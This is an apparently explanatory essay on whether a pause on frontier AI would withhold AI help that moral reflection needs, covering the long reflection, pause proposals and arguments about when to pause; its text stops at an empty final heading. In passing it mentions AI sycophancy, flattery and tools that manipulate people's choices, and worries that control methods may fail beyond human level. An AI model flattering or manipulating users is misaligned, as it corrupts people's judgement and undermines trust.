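# Does pausing AI give up the AI help that moral reflection needs?

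## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A pause on AI is a halt to building AI systems more capable than a set level. Most people who want a pause worry about safety, but some also argue that people should have time to think about their values before they make choices that later generations cannot undo. In their view, frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, may soon force such choices on humanity. Thinking about values in this way is called moral reflection. It means working out, alone or with others, what one should value and do, and it includes learning the relevant facts. Critics object that people would reflect better with the help of AI, so a pause would slow the reflection it was meant to allow time for.

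An imaginary case makes the objection easier to examine. A government asks a panel of sixty citizens whether the law should let AI systems own property, such as bank accounts, shares or land. The panel may work for a year without AI help, or for a month with as much as it likes.

Whichever option the panel picks, its members need to know that the law already lets companies own property, although companies feel nothing. Otherwise they will misjudge how strange it would be to let AI systems own property. They would also have to find out why lawmakers gave companies that right, who is responsible for a company's debts, and whether anyone can tell if an AI system has interests that property could protect.

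They also need forecasts, because an AI that owns capital could reinvest its gains without ever retiring or leaving an estate to heirs. They need to estimate how much of the country's capital such AIs might hold after thirty years, and whether those AIs could pay for lobbying to keep their rights. If so, the panel's advice might lead to lock-in, a state in which people can no longer correct their values or institutions.

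None of that settles what the law ought to be. One member will argue that property exists to protect its owner's interests, so a thing without interests has no claim to property. Another will answer that companies own property because it is convenient for everybody else, and AI systems could do the same. The panel has to find arguments like these and test them on awkward cases. It also has to hear from people unlike its own members, perhaps a bookkeeper who expects to compete with AI systems that own property, or a believer whose faith reserves ownership for persons. Some members then have to change their minds, which tends to be slow.

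How the two offers compare depends a good deal on which of these jobs AI can speed up. Suppose reading, forecasting and sifting arguments would take nine months of the year, and listening and coming to accept a new view would take three. Even if AI did the nine months' work instantly, three months of work would remain, and the panel has only one month. The month can match the year only if the work that stays at human pace would take no more than one of the twelve months.

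That sum treats AI purely as a faster way of doing the same things, though. A forecast that sixty citizens could not produce in any amount of time, or an objection that none of them would ever have thought of, might be worth more than the eleven extra months. (The choice is also starker than a real pause need be, since models already in use may stay available.)

### The long reflection

The most ambitious version of thinking first and acting later is the long reflection, an idea of the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. *What is existential security* quotes the three-phase strategy for humanity from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020): reach existential security, hold the long reflection, then achieve our potential. Existential security means that the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity's prospects is low and stays low. After that, people can take their time considering which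 future would best realise humanity's potential, according to the passage that *For A Deep Reflection* reproduces.

MacAskill had described the idea two years earlier in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018). Earlier generations felt sure of moral views that now look abominable, and MacAskill thinks it very unlikely that the present generation is any different. He therefore suggested that, once extinction risk is basically zero, perhaps ten billion people would spend ten thousand years working out what is of value. In the meantime, nobody would set off for the stars or commit civilisation to one particular plan. Ten thousand years is short compared with a future of billions of years, and MacAskill likened it to a few minutes' thought before choosing a career. The reference entry *Long reflection* collects other proposed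 lengths, from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

For the long reflection, MacAskill's later book *What We Owe the Future* recommends cultural diversity and fairly free migration, because people who leave one society for another provide some evidence about which is better to live in. *The long reflection as the great stagnation*, a critical essay that quotes those passages, warns that a civilisation that stopped growing in order to think might get worse at thinking. It argues that commerce and engineering reward people for reasoning well about the world, and that without growth people turn to fighting over existing wealth, often with moral propaganda. The essay criticises a harsh, anti-growth form of the long reflection, which its author admits may not be what MacAskill meant.

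The difficult question in the dispute about pausing is whether the long reflection comes before or after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all mental tasks. The early statements are ambiguous. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill pictured a world with "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", and a research agenda reprinted in *Quotes about the long reflection* allows for "improved cognitive ability". Either phrase could refer to machines or to enhanced people.

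*The Long (Self-)Correction*, by the computer scientist Wei Dai (2026), argues that humans are at present too flawed, in philosophy and strategy among other things, to build extremely powerful AI, and that fixing the flaws will take a long process that may fail. In the comments, Dai asked Ord when the long reflection was supposed to happen. Ord replied in 2026 that he had imagined it before superintelligence, and thought MacAskill had too. One reason he gave was that humanity doesn't have to run the risk of getting to superintelligence. In an ideally managed world, he said, people would instead develop "lots of narrower and safer tools", such as Wikipedia, theorem provers (programs that construct or check mathematical proofs) and the mathematics software Mathematica.

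Ord added that the long reflection would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading humanity through the galaxy, until people could be sure that the risk was low or unavoidable, or until they had found a safer version. This partly answers the worry about stagnation, since ordinary commerce and engineering could continue.

Ord is the best source on what he meant, but MacAskill's position is less clear. In the Future of Life Institute's 2018 podcast *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*, the host described people first solving the technical problem of controlling AI, on the way to what might be superintelligence, and then beginning the long reflection. MacAskill agreed: "then comes the million years of philosophy". His essay *Viatopia*, published by Forethought in 2026, presents the long reflection as one possible form of "viatopia",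 an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future. He introduces viatopia as a way to think about what should come after superintelligence.

The effect of a pause depends on when the long reflection happens. If it comes after superintelligence, a pause postpones both the reflection and the most powerful AI that could help with it. If it comes before, as Ord pictures it, people can reflect with tools well short of the frontier, and a pause on frontier models might hinder them little. However, Ord's examples are modest tools. None of them does moral philosophy, and their output is fairly easy to check, since readers can test whether a proof is valid and look up a Wikipedia article's references. Most questions in ethics and long-range strategy are hard-to-check questions, with no agreed answers and no quick feedback.

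A pause also differs from a long reflection. It would probably be far shorter, and it would begin while humanity is still in danger. Ord thinks humanity should deal with the current dangers before it starts to reflect, which makes a pause at most a step toward the long reflection. Dai doubts that order, because people with humanity's present flaws could steer even a well-protected reflection into a dead end. Dai thinks humanity will be secure only once those flaws are largely corrected.

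### Four kinds of AI assistance

In this debate, AI assistance means using AI to help people reflect by forecasting, mapping arguments, supporting deliberation or doing philosophy. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research organisation Forethought, lists applications that could help humanity through dangerous decades. Its "epistemic applications", which help people see challenges coming and work out what to do, are forecasting, "collective epistemics" (chiefly checking facts and rating how reliable other systems are) and philosophy. The paper does not list argument mapping, and it puts negotiation tools, which overlap with support for deliberation, under a separate heading for coordination.

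Forecasting is the easiest to picture. The panel asks how much of the country's capital AI owners might hold in thirty years, and gets a probability for each range along with the assumptions behind it. Forethought's *Design sketches* on strategic awareness (February 2026) imagined a version as simple as a web search, with answers as good as those of superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting events. Unlike a moral argument, a forecast can eventually be checked against what happens. But the panel reports next month, so its members would have to judge the tool by its record on shorter questions.

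Argument mapping means laying out claims, reasons and objections as a diagram or structured list. If four thousand people wrote to the panel, an AI model could sort their letters into a few dozen distinct points, attach each point to the claim it supports or attacks, and mark the objections that nobody has answered. Forethought's closest sketch to this is "deep briefing", in *Design Sketches* (2026), a January note on tools for personal decisions. Someone facing a decision gets a summary of the main considerations and trade-offs, can expand any part for more detail, and can ask for lists of pros and cons. Forethought's researchers want the person to keep making the decision, because a habit of outsourcing decisions could gradually disempower humanity if people took it too far.

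Support for deliberation covers help with the discussion itself. An AI model might check a factual claim while the panel is debating it, restate the minority's case in words the minority accepts, or draft a joint statement for the members to criticize. For someone thinking alone, the same note describes "reflection scaffolding", a coach that asks probing questions and pushes back where that would help.

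The 2025 catalogue includes two quite different forms of AI for philosophy. An AI system can help people with their own moral reflection, or it can tackle the hard question directly. The panel might ask for the best objections to its draft reasoning, or it might ask whether something without feelings can have interests and accept the answer. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, MacAskill favoured having AI systems do moral philosophy and give people arguments, perhaps even create new experiences that inform moral judgement, while people keep the decisions or hand them over very gradually. He said that telling AI systems to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do".

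Using AI to do philosophy also raises questions in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to tell whether it has made progress. Without some answer to those questions, the panel cannot easily tell whether what an AI writes is deep or just fluent.

### The argument in four premises

The objection to pausing addresses only one reason for a pause, so someone could accept all of it and still want a pause because frontier AI is dangerous. The objection also depends on all of its premises. If AI has little to offer moral reflection, or if a pause leaves the useful tools in place, people lose nothing that matters. The objection also fails if the extra time is worth more than the lost help, or if the help would have made people's thinking worse. Each premise can be partly true, or true for forecasting but not for philosophy.

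1. AI can do or improve much of the work of moral reflection. Tests of AI skill in forecasting, argument and philosophy bear on this premise, as do experiments and public trials in which people deliberate with AI. So do theoretical arguments that AI is least reliable on moral questions. Good scores are easiest to get where an answer key exists, so a high score in forecasting doesn't carry over automatically to ethics.

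2. A pause would withhold that help. The evidence here is mostly in the texts of the pause proposals, which lay down what developers must stop and what everyone may go on using. It also matters what the tools still lack. According to Forethought, general AI progress will drive many of these applications, but specialised data, better interfaces and users' willingness to adopt them can bring particular ones forward. A halt to more capable models need not halt any of that other work.

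3. The loss outweighs the time gained. This premise turns on theoretical arguments about when to pause: now, or later, when AI can help more, perhaps around human-level AI, which does most jobs as well as or better than skilled people. Trials with people add some evidence on how much a given amount of AI help improves a discussion. The form of the restriction matters too. A slowdown, in which development continues at a deliberately reduced pace, delays the help, while a permanent ban, a pause with no intended end, gives up for good whatever help only stronger models could provide.

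4. People can have the help without corrupting the reflection. Forethought's January 2026 note warns that its helpful tools have close relatives that constrain or manipulate people's choices. Experiments on persuasion test how far AI can move people's views, by fair means or foul. Experiments and usage records also show how common sycophancy is (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), and how often people slide into deference, adopting an AI's answer because the AI gave it, without weighing the reasons. Measurements of variety in people's views and wording bear on homogenization, the loss of that variety. If all sixty panel members consulted the same model and came back unanimous, the government would not know whether it had sixty opinions or one.

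## What pause proposals would stop and what they would leave in use

Whether a pause would withhold AI assistance (premise 2) depends on the proposal. Several would end large training runs, one would ban only superintelligence, and a letter that more than a thousand AI company employees signed in 2026 would not stop anything yet.

Most of the proposals concern training, the computation that turns text and other data into a model. People can use a trained model for years without further training, so a ban on training leaves existing models available unless it also covers their use or the computers they run on.

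### What each proposal covers

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not stop all AI research and that people could keep using systems already on the market. The signatories also wanted laboratories to spend the time making existing systems more accurate and trustworthy. The laboratories continued training despite the letter.

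Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for TIME, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He also wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train and run models. The one exception he might have allowed, for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and not on text from the internet, would be little use to a citizens' panel on property law.

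The campaign group PauseAI (2024) kept the letter's threshold but dropped its six-month limit. Training above GPT-4's level would stop until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. By February 2025 PauseAI had replaced the threshold with "the most powerful general AI systems". The new wording is vaguer but would probably take away less of the AI help that reflection needs. GPT-4 is so old that the earlier version would prevent companies from training replacements for the models people now rely on. The later version seems to allow new models that are less powerful than those at the frontier. It also covers only general systems, so developers could still build the narrower tools that Ord has in mind for the long reflection.

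The one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only when scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports going ahead. An accompanying paragraph welcomes "innovative" AI tools for the health and prosperity they may bring. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. The ban is not permanent in the sense used here, though, because it would end once its conditions were met, even if nobody can say when that will be.

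Taken literally, the statement would deprive moral reflection of very little AI help for now. Developers could keep releasing better models, including human-level AI, as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. But a developer may not know before a training run whether the resulting model will be superintelligent, so a government that took the prohibition seriously would probably stop development before reaching that level.

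MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the institute's draft treaty as an example of an agreement that would answer the calls for a prohibition. The full version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research while preserving access to current, safe applications. The halt has no fixed end date and would last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Critics have complained that the treaty has no exit plan. In a discussion of the *New Report* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that the treaty creates an international body with the power to change the rules.

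The main proposals of 2026 came from inside the AI companies and are milder. In July, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later. Zvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories wanted governments to prepare the mechanisms and did not ask anyone to change the pace now, so the letter would not halt any AI work or set a length for a pause.

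Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and that one of its benefits is more time for public deliberation. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation instead. The most specific part of that legislation is a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen this period.

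That waiting period restricts only one use of a model, so it would not stop a citizens' panel from using the new model on the day its training ended, if the company chose to release it. Another part of Amodei's plan could affect the panel more, because it would let the government block releases, training runs and internal deployments that pose an unacceptable risk to the public.

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Like the 2025 statement, it would restrict only AI near the top of the capability range.

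| Proposal | What would stop | What people could still use | How long, and what would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute | Training above GPT-4's level | Everything on the market | At least six months |
| Yudkowsky's essay in TIME | Large training runs and large GPU clusters | Models that run without a large cluster | Indefinite |
| The 2025 version from PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general systems | Existing models and narrow systems, by implication | Until people can build such systems safely and control them democratically |
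| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | Any AI short of superintelligence | Until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| The draft treaty from MIRI | Training above a set scale, and dangerous AI research | Current applications that count as safe | Until development can proceed without catastrophic risk |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Everything | No period |
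| The legislative plan from Amodei | Use of a much stronger model to build its successors, plus anything the government blocks | Existing models, and new ones unless blocked | 60 to 90 days per model at first |

### Help withdrawn and help never built

A pause could take away the AI help people have today, or it could prevent better help that developers would otherwise have built. Suppose the sixty citizens meet a year after a pause begins. If the pause took today's models out of service, the members would have to sort the four thousand letters themselves. If it only stopped new models, they could still sort the letters in an afternoon, but they would lack whatever another year of progress would have added, perhaps a better forecast of how much capital AI owners will hold, or an objection that no current model would find.

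Nearly all these proposals would stop only AI help that has not yet been built. The institute's explanation of the 2023 letter excluded existing systems from the pause, PauseAI wrote only about training, and Scher and colleagues included continued access to existing systems in the summary of their treaty. Yudkowsky's essay is the clear exception, because closing the large clusters would also shut down most of the AI services that people now use. Training was probably his target, since he described the clusters as the places where the most powerful AIs are refined.

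The MIRI draft could also withdraw some help, because it protects current applications only if they are safe. Safety is hard to judge for a general-purpose model. The model that sorts the panel's letters may also be able to find security holes in a hospital's computers, and a regulator can't easily remove that ability while keeping the first. If the regulator decided that the strongest current models were unsafe, the panel would have to use weaker ones.

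A pause may also keep people from using a better model that already exists. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. An unreleased model is no more useful to the panel than one nobody has trained, but it could be made available much sooner because the company would only have to release it.

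How much AI help a pause would keep from being built depends mainly on how long it lasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projected that Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated a delay of about four months for superintelligence. The delays are short because researchers could keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both estimates rely on a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they are not independent, and Lifland calls his own figures highly uncertain.

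The objection has little force against Amodei's plan, which would delay the next generation of AI help by only a few months. The plan would also give people only a few extra months to reflect, which Gould and Bostock note is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

Under the MIRI treaty or PauseAI's proposal, the loss of AI help that never gets built could become serious, because a halt without an end date might last for decades. Each month of a halt may also prevent more progress than it once would have. The Straits Times reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that pace would have continued without a pause, the AI help the panel has would quickly fall further behind what it might have had.

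### How help can improve while the model stays the same

That gap need not be the whole story, because the help people get from a model can improve even if nobody retrains it. Take the panel's letters again. With an unchanged model, its staff could:

- give the model a checked collection of company law and its history, so that it answers from those documents and not from memory;
- sort two hundred letters by hand, and use them as a test to find out which instructions to the model produce the fewest mistakes;
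- write software that has the model extract each argument, then has it look for replies in the other letters, and rejects any quotation that does not match the original.

They could also use more computing on each question, by letting the model reason for longer or answer many times and compare the results. A better interface would let a member click on an argument and read the letters behind it. If half the panel has never opened the tool, a few hours of training may improve the discussion more than a stronger model would.

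The gains from software and computing can be large, at least on problems with clear answers. In December 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract visual puzzles, reported results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model alone solved 31% of them, at $0.81 a puzzle. With software from the startup Poetiq built around it, the same model solved 54%, at about $31 a puzzle. The software has the model propose a solution, checks it against the puzzle's worked examples, and sends it back for revision. In the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored about 53% without such software, at roughly $2 a puzzle. Adding the software therefore improved the score about as much as switching to the new model did, but at many times the cost.

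More computing can also improve results without changing the model. In its January 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that a model got 71% of problems from an American mathematics competition right on average. When the researchers had the same model answer each problem many times and took the most common answer, it got about 87% right.

These methods succeeded because Poetiq's software had worked examples to check against, and DeepSeek's researchers could count votes on problems that each had one short numerical answer. Much of the panel's work has neither worked examples nor answers of that kind. If the panel's staff asked a model sixty-four times whether an AI should own property, they would learn which answer the model tends to write, but not whether it was right. More attempts might still turn up more objections for the members to judge. The gains will probably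 carry over best to finding documents, sorting letters and forecasting, and least to questions whose answers are hard to check.

### Proposals that would limit these improvements too

People who want a pause for safety have a reason to worry about these same gains. If software can raise an existing model as far as a new release would, a limit on training alone lets dangerous abilities keep growing. Lifland's estimates point the same way. Anthropic has put off the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and he calculates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. (He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.)

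Some proposals therefore go beyond a fixed limit on training. *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for an international cap on the computing used to train any model, and a procedure for lowering it as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues would restrict some AI research. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

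How much this would hold back the panel's tools depends on which research the drafters restrict. A general method for making models reason better would help the panel, but it would also help someone trying to build superintelligence, so a strict treaty would probably forbid it. Hardly anyone would worry about a collection of documents on company law, a clearer display of the letters or a training course for members. Software that makes a model check its own arguments falls somewhere in between.

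Limits on computing are similar. If governments closed the large clusters, as Yudkowsky proposed, the panel could not make up for an older model by running it sixty-four times on each question. A ban on large training runs alone might instead leave companies with more machines for answering users.

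## Arguments about pausing now or when AI can help more

People would lose little AI help in a pause of a few months but could lose a lot in an open-ended halt. Whether that loss outweighs the time gained (premise 3) depends partly on when the pause begins. If governments waited until AI could do much of the work of moral reflection, people would have both the extra time and strong AI help. By then, though, a pause might be harder to arrange, or somebody might already have done something irreversible.

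Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has argued for waiting to pause until AI can help more, while Wei Dai has argued for pausing now. They were discussing Better Futures, a series of Forethought essays on how to improve the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill, who wrote much of the series, puts the expected value of such a future at 5 to 10% of what it could be. Dai was surprised that someone with such a low estimate did not want an immediate pause.

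### What waiting could add

Dai argued that some chances to improve the future come early in AI development, and that without a pause people will miss them for good because so few are working on them. During a pause, those few could study metaphilosophy, look for ways to make AI better at moral reasoning, and recruit others before development resumed. They could also press companies to build AI that is unsure which moral views are right but still tries to do what is right. The first human-level AIs might then give critical advice instead of flattery.

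Davidson replied that AI could greatly speed up work of this kind. He guessed that, for each of Dai's examples, a pause would do more good, "plausibly by 10x", if it came when AI could already help significantly. He would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He called his view very tentative, and said that a world on the verge of an international pause would still be better than the actual one.

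If the tenfold figure applied to the citizens' panel on AI property, its members would get as far in one month with a later model as in ten months with a current one. Davidson did not base the figure on a measurement. He expects a large gain because philosophers only need to think, while experimental scientists have to wait for results. He therefore expects AI to speed up philosophy more than experimental science, though less than mathematics and programming, provided that it can do philosophy properly at all. Dai has also called it plausible that philosophy could speed up more than science for this reason, but he fears that AI will be especially weak at philosophy.

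That reasoning applies better to a philosopher working alone than to sixty citizens, who also have to listen to one another and change their minds at their own pace. So even if Davidson is right about research, the gain for reflection as a whole could be much smaller than tenfold.

MacAskill has had some of this help already. In early 2026 he was developing the "saturation view", a theory for comparing futures with different populations, in which further copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. According to a summary by the podcast host Rob Wiblin, MacAskill credited ChatGPT Pro with an enormous boost because it let him work out mathematical parts of the theory that were beyond his training. For those parts, tenfold may even be too low. But mathematics is the part of philosophy in which readers can check every step, so his experience is little evidence of how much AI would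 help someone decide whether variety matters. He also used a model already on the market, so a pause on training new ones would not have taken this help away.

This also makes "wait until AI can help" less definite than it sounds. Davidson thinks a pause shortly after GPT-4's release would have produced almost nothing useful. Current models can do far more, so the moment he wants to wait for may have arrived for some kinds of work.

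### MacAskill's case for a pause at human level

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said "yes, definitely" to slowing down or pausing at human level, a phrase he credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He meant the point at which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Progress could then speed itself up, which people in the field call an intelligence explosion. He thinks this could be both the fastest and the most dangerous period, so extra time would be worth most then.

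AI assistance was only one of MacAskill's reasons for favouring a later pause. By then AI would also have affected more people's lives, so governments would be more alert and more likely to regulate. Safety researchers would learn more because they could study the generation of models just before the dangerous one. MacAskill suggested that a panel of leading experts, including some sceptics, should declare when the intelligence explosion has begun. Countries would then meet in an international convention to decide what to do over the following year or years.

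A pause that depends on such a declaration has to come at the right moment. MacAskill reported Davidson and colleagues' best guess that automating AI research might compress about five years of progress into one. At that speed, if the convention took six months to agree, AI would make two and a half years of progress before the pause began. The panel on AI property would have a better model to consult, but the danger the pause was meant to avoid might be much closer.

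But MacAskill thought that pausing now, by banning new training runs, would be counterproductive. Less careful companies would catch up with the leading ones, so more developers would be at the frontier when the ban ended. Companies could also keep buying chips and building chip factories during the ban, so AI research would restart with far more computing power once the ban ended or somebody broke it. MacAskill would rather have AI begin to automate research while the stock of chips is still small, because he expects the intelligence explosion would then be slower and level off sooner.

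If he is right, a badly designed early pause would give people more time to reflect now but less later, when they need it most. The argument is weaker against a pause that also limits chips. MacAskill thought that version was more promising, though he worried that lagging developers would still catch up and that the factories would still be ready to produce. Part of his criticism also doesn't apply to MIRI's draft treaty, which restricts both the scale of training and some AI research.

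He also objected, more practically, that campaigners could ask for less drastic measures that governments are much more likely to adopt, such as a rule that every frontier company must publish how its AI should behave and show that it behaves that way. But he agreed with Wiblin that governments should prepare for a pause. For example, they could track who owns how many chips, and the United States and China could plan how to destroy an agreed number of them together if the danger became too great.

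### Whether one pause helps or hinders the next

Dai asked why humanity could not pause several times. The arguments so far assume that it must choose between an early pause and a late one. He argued that an early pause would set a precedent and leave behind the institutions that a later one needs. If the early pause ended only after people had learned to build AI that is good at philosophy and strategy, the AI available for the next pause would also be more useful.

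Davidson usually treats willingness to pause as limited and asks when to use it. He said it might be limited because irresponsible developers could catch up during each pause, and because advanced AI might improve medicine and so help people alive today survive. He granted that a pause now might make another more likely, though it could also make another less likely if people saw nothing useful come of it. Dai conceded that if humanity has the willpower for only one short pause, it is unclear when to use it.

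There is hardly any evidence on this point. The companies ignored the 2023 call for a pause, so nobody has seen how the public reacts when one ends. My guess is no better than theirs, but each man's prediction fits a different kind of pause. A pause with a stated goal, such as a working system for tracking chips, would produce a concrete result even if philosophers made no progress. A six-month pause with no goal beyond reflection would be much easier to call a waste of time.

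Davidson also asked whether the goal Dai has in mind is possible with today's AI. Developers may have to train new models to make AI good at philosophy, and a strict pause might forbid that work, even though it is what Dai wants the pause for. PauseAI's more recent wording would leave room for it, but a treaty that restricts general research on AI reasoning might not.

Davidson would prefer a slowdown to a full stop if both caused the same total delay. Suppose developers need two years to reach some level of capability, and governments want to add another two. Governments could halt all progress for two years and then let it run at full speed, or they could spread the same progress over four years. Davidson argued that a slowdown would let developers encounter problems with controlling AI as they arise, try out solutions, and keep making AI better at philosophy. The citizens' panel would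 also benefit, since it would have a somewhat better model each year.

Change could still feel fast during a slowdown, however. Rodriguez and Cox, of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe "Plan A", the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal that the United States and China agree to slow AI development and keep the process reversible. Even under this plan, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, and change would seem faster than in any earlier period of history. People who had just lost their jobs would have plenty of time to consider AI property rights, but they might not do so calmly, and the facts would change during their discussions.

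### Whether a later pause would be harder to get

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that arguing about when to pause is itself harmful. She argues that "Pause NOW" is the clearest demand, and that people who try to pick the perfect moment make agreement harder to reach. She would stop first, sort out the technical details afterwards, and leave the benefits of AI until the danger has passed. Davidson accepted that quibbling over dates could be damaging if it made any pause less likely, and he supports efforts to bring a pause closer.

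In a separate discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman warned Elmore that if the United States paused while China continued, the race would become tighter and the United States would have less room to pause later, when it matters more. Elmore answered that she wants an international pause, though she thinks one by the United States alone would also help, because other countries would no longer have American research to copy. Shulman's warning does not settle the dispute between Davidson and Dai, who compared international pauses, but it does show how a failed attempt at an early pause could use up some of Davidson's budget.

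Michael Dickens (2026) argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that a pause at human level would probably be harder to get than a pause now. Human-level AI would be extremely profitable, so companies would lobby hard to keep improving it. It would also speed up research into more capable AI, probably more than it would speed up safety research, because gains in capability are easier to measure. If one person in a garage could then do what used to take a team of PhDs, inspectors would struggle to find secret projects.

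Dickens also doubts that the leading companies would stop voluntarily. Some people want responsible developers to stay ahead and then, at the last moment, use their lead to do safety work. A company would then have to weigh a sure loss of profit against a possible catastrophe, and Dickens expects the pressure to distort its judgement. He adds that human-level AI could change society so much that plans made today would no longer work.

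Dickens also acknowledges that the public already dislikes AI, and would dislike it much more if it took people's jobs. That anger could create enough political will to outweigh the money. He hopes it will, but does not think this is a reason to put off trying. The public reaction is the biggest uncertainty in his argument, because mass unemployment would push companies and voters in opposite directions. MacAskill relies on much the same effect when he hopes that more experience of AI will make governments take it more seriously.

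Waiting to pause could also mean pausing too late. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thought that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*. He would slow development now, because he sees no compelling evidence that the companies' methods for controlling AI will still work once AI surpasses people. If superintelligence does arrive that soon, a pause planned for two years' time might barely begin before then. Dickens says in a footnote that by the time governments have agreed on a pause "as soon as possible", AI may already be at human level. In that case, supporters of pausing now and supporters of pausing later would end up asking for the same pause.

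### A rough model of the choice

A simple calculation, meant only as an illustration, brings these disagreements together. Count the benefit of a pause now as 1. Let *m* be how many times as much the same pause would achieve later, thanks to better AI help. Let *p*₁ be the chance of getting a pause by trying now and *p*₂ the chance of getting one by waiting. Let *r* be the risk that something irreversible happens in the meantime and makes the later pause useless. Waiting is better if

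*m* × *p*₂ × (1 − *r*) > *p*₁.

Suppose the chance of a pause is 20% now and 10% later, roughly in line with Dickens's argument, and the risk of irreversible harm in between is 10%. (These numbers are invented.) With Davidson's tenfold gain, the left side is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9. That is well above 0.2, so waiting is much better on these numbers.

But the tenfold gain may apply to only part of the work. If AI makes a share *s* of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest at human pace, then

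*m* = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/10).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up tenfold | *m* | Value of waiting | Better choice (pausing now is worth 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10 | 0.90 | Wait |
| 90% | 5.3 | 0.47 | Wait |
| 75% | 3.1 | 0.28 | Wait |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.16 | Pause now |

The row for 75% matches the opening example, in which AI could take over nine of the panel's twelve months of work. Waiting is still better, but only slightly. Pausing now becomes better if the risk of irreversible harm is above about 35%, or if the chance of a later pause is below about 7%. With a full tenfold gain, the risk would have to be above 80% for pausing now to be better.

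When AI can speed up only half the work, speeding up that half further hardly helps. Even an AI that did its half instantly would only double what the pause achieves, and waiting would be worth 0.18. With these chances, waiting is better only if AI can speed up at least 61% of the work. But if public anger made a later pause more likely than one now, say 30% compared with 20%, waiting would be better even if AI didn't help.

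The calculation changes if there can be several pauses, as Dai suggests. Suppose people try for one now and another later, and the benefits add up. With the tenfold gain, trying twice is better than only waiting unless the early attempt lowers the chance of a later pause from 10% to below about 7.8%. A modest backlash would therefore be enough to justify Davidson's caution. If AI speeds up only half the work, trying now is worth more than waiting, even if it rules out a later pause.

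The model treats its numbers as independent, but they are not. An AI that could do most of the work of reflection could probably do much of the work of building its successor, so the progress that raises *m* may also raise *r*. That progress would also raise profits and unemployment, which push *p*₂ in opposite directions. The model also compares pauses of equal length, although a government might manage a two-year pause now but only a two-month pause in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

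The model also leaves out what people can do without a pause. MacAskill replied to Dai that developers could train AI for these problems and build software around it, so that it starts on them months earlier. Governments could arrange for their most important decision-makers to hear the results. Such work would reduce the benefit of any pause. The model also doesn't count what a pause does for safety, or allow for AI help that makes people's thinking worse. If AI help did that, *m* could be less than 1, and waiting would do harm even if a later pause were just as likely.

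### When extra time brings increasing returns

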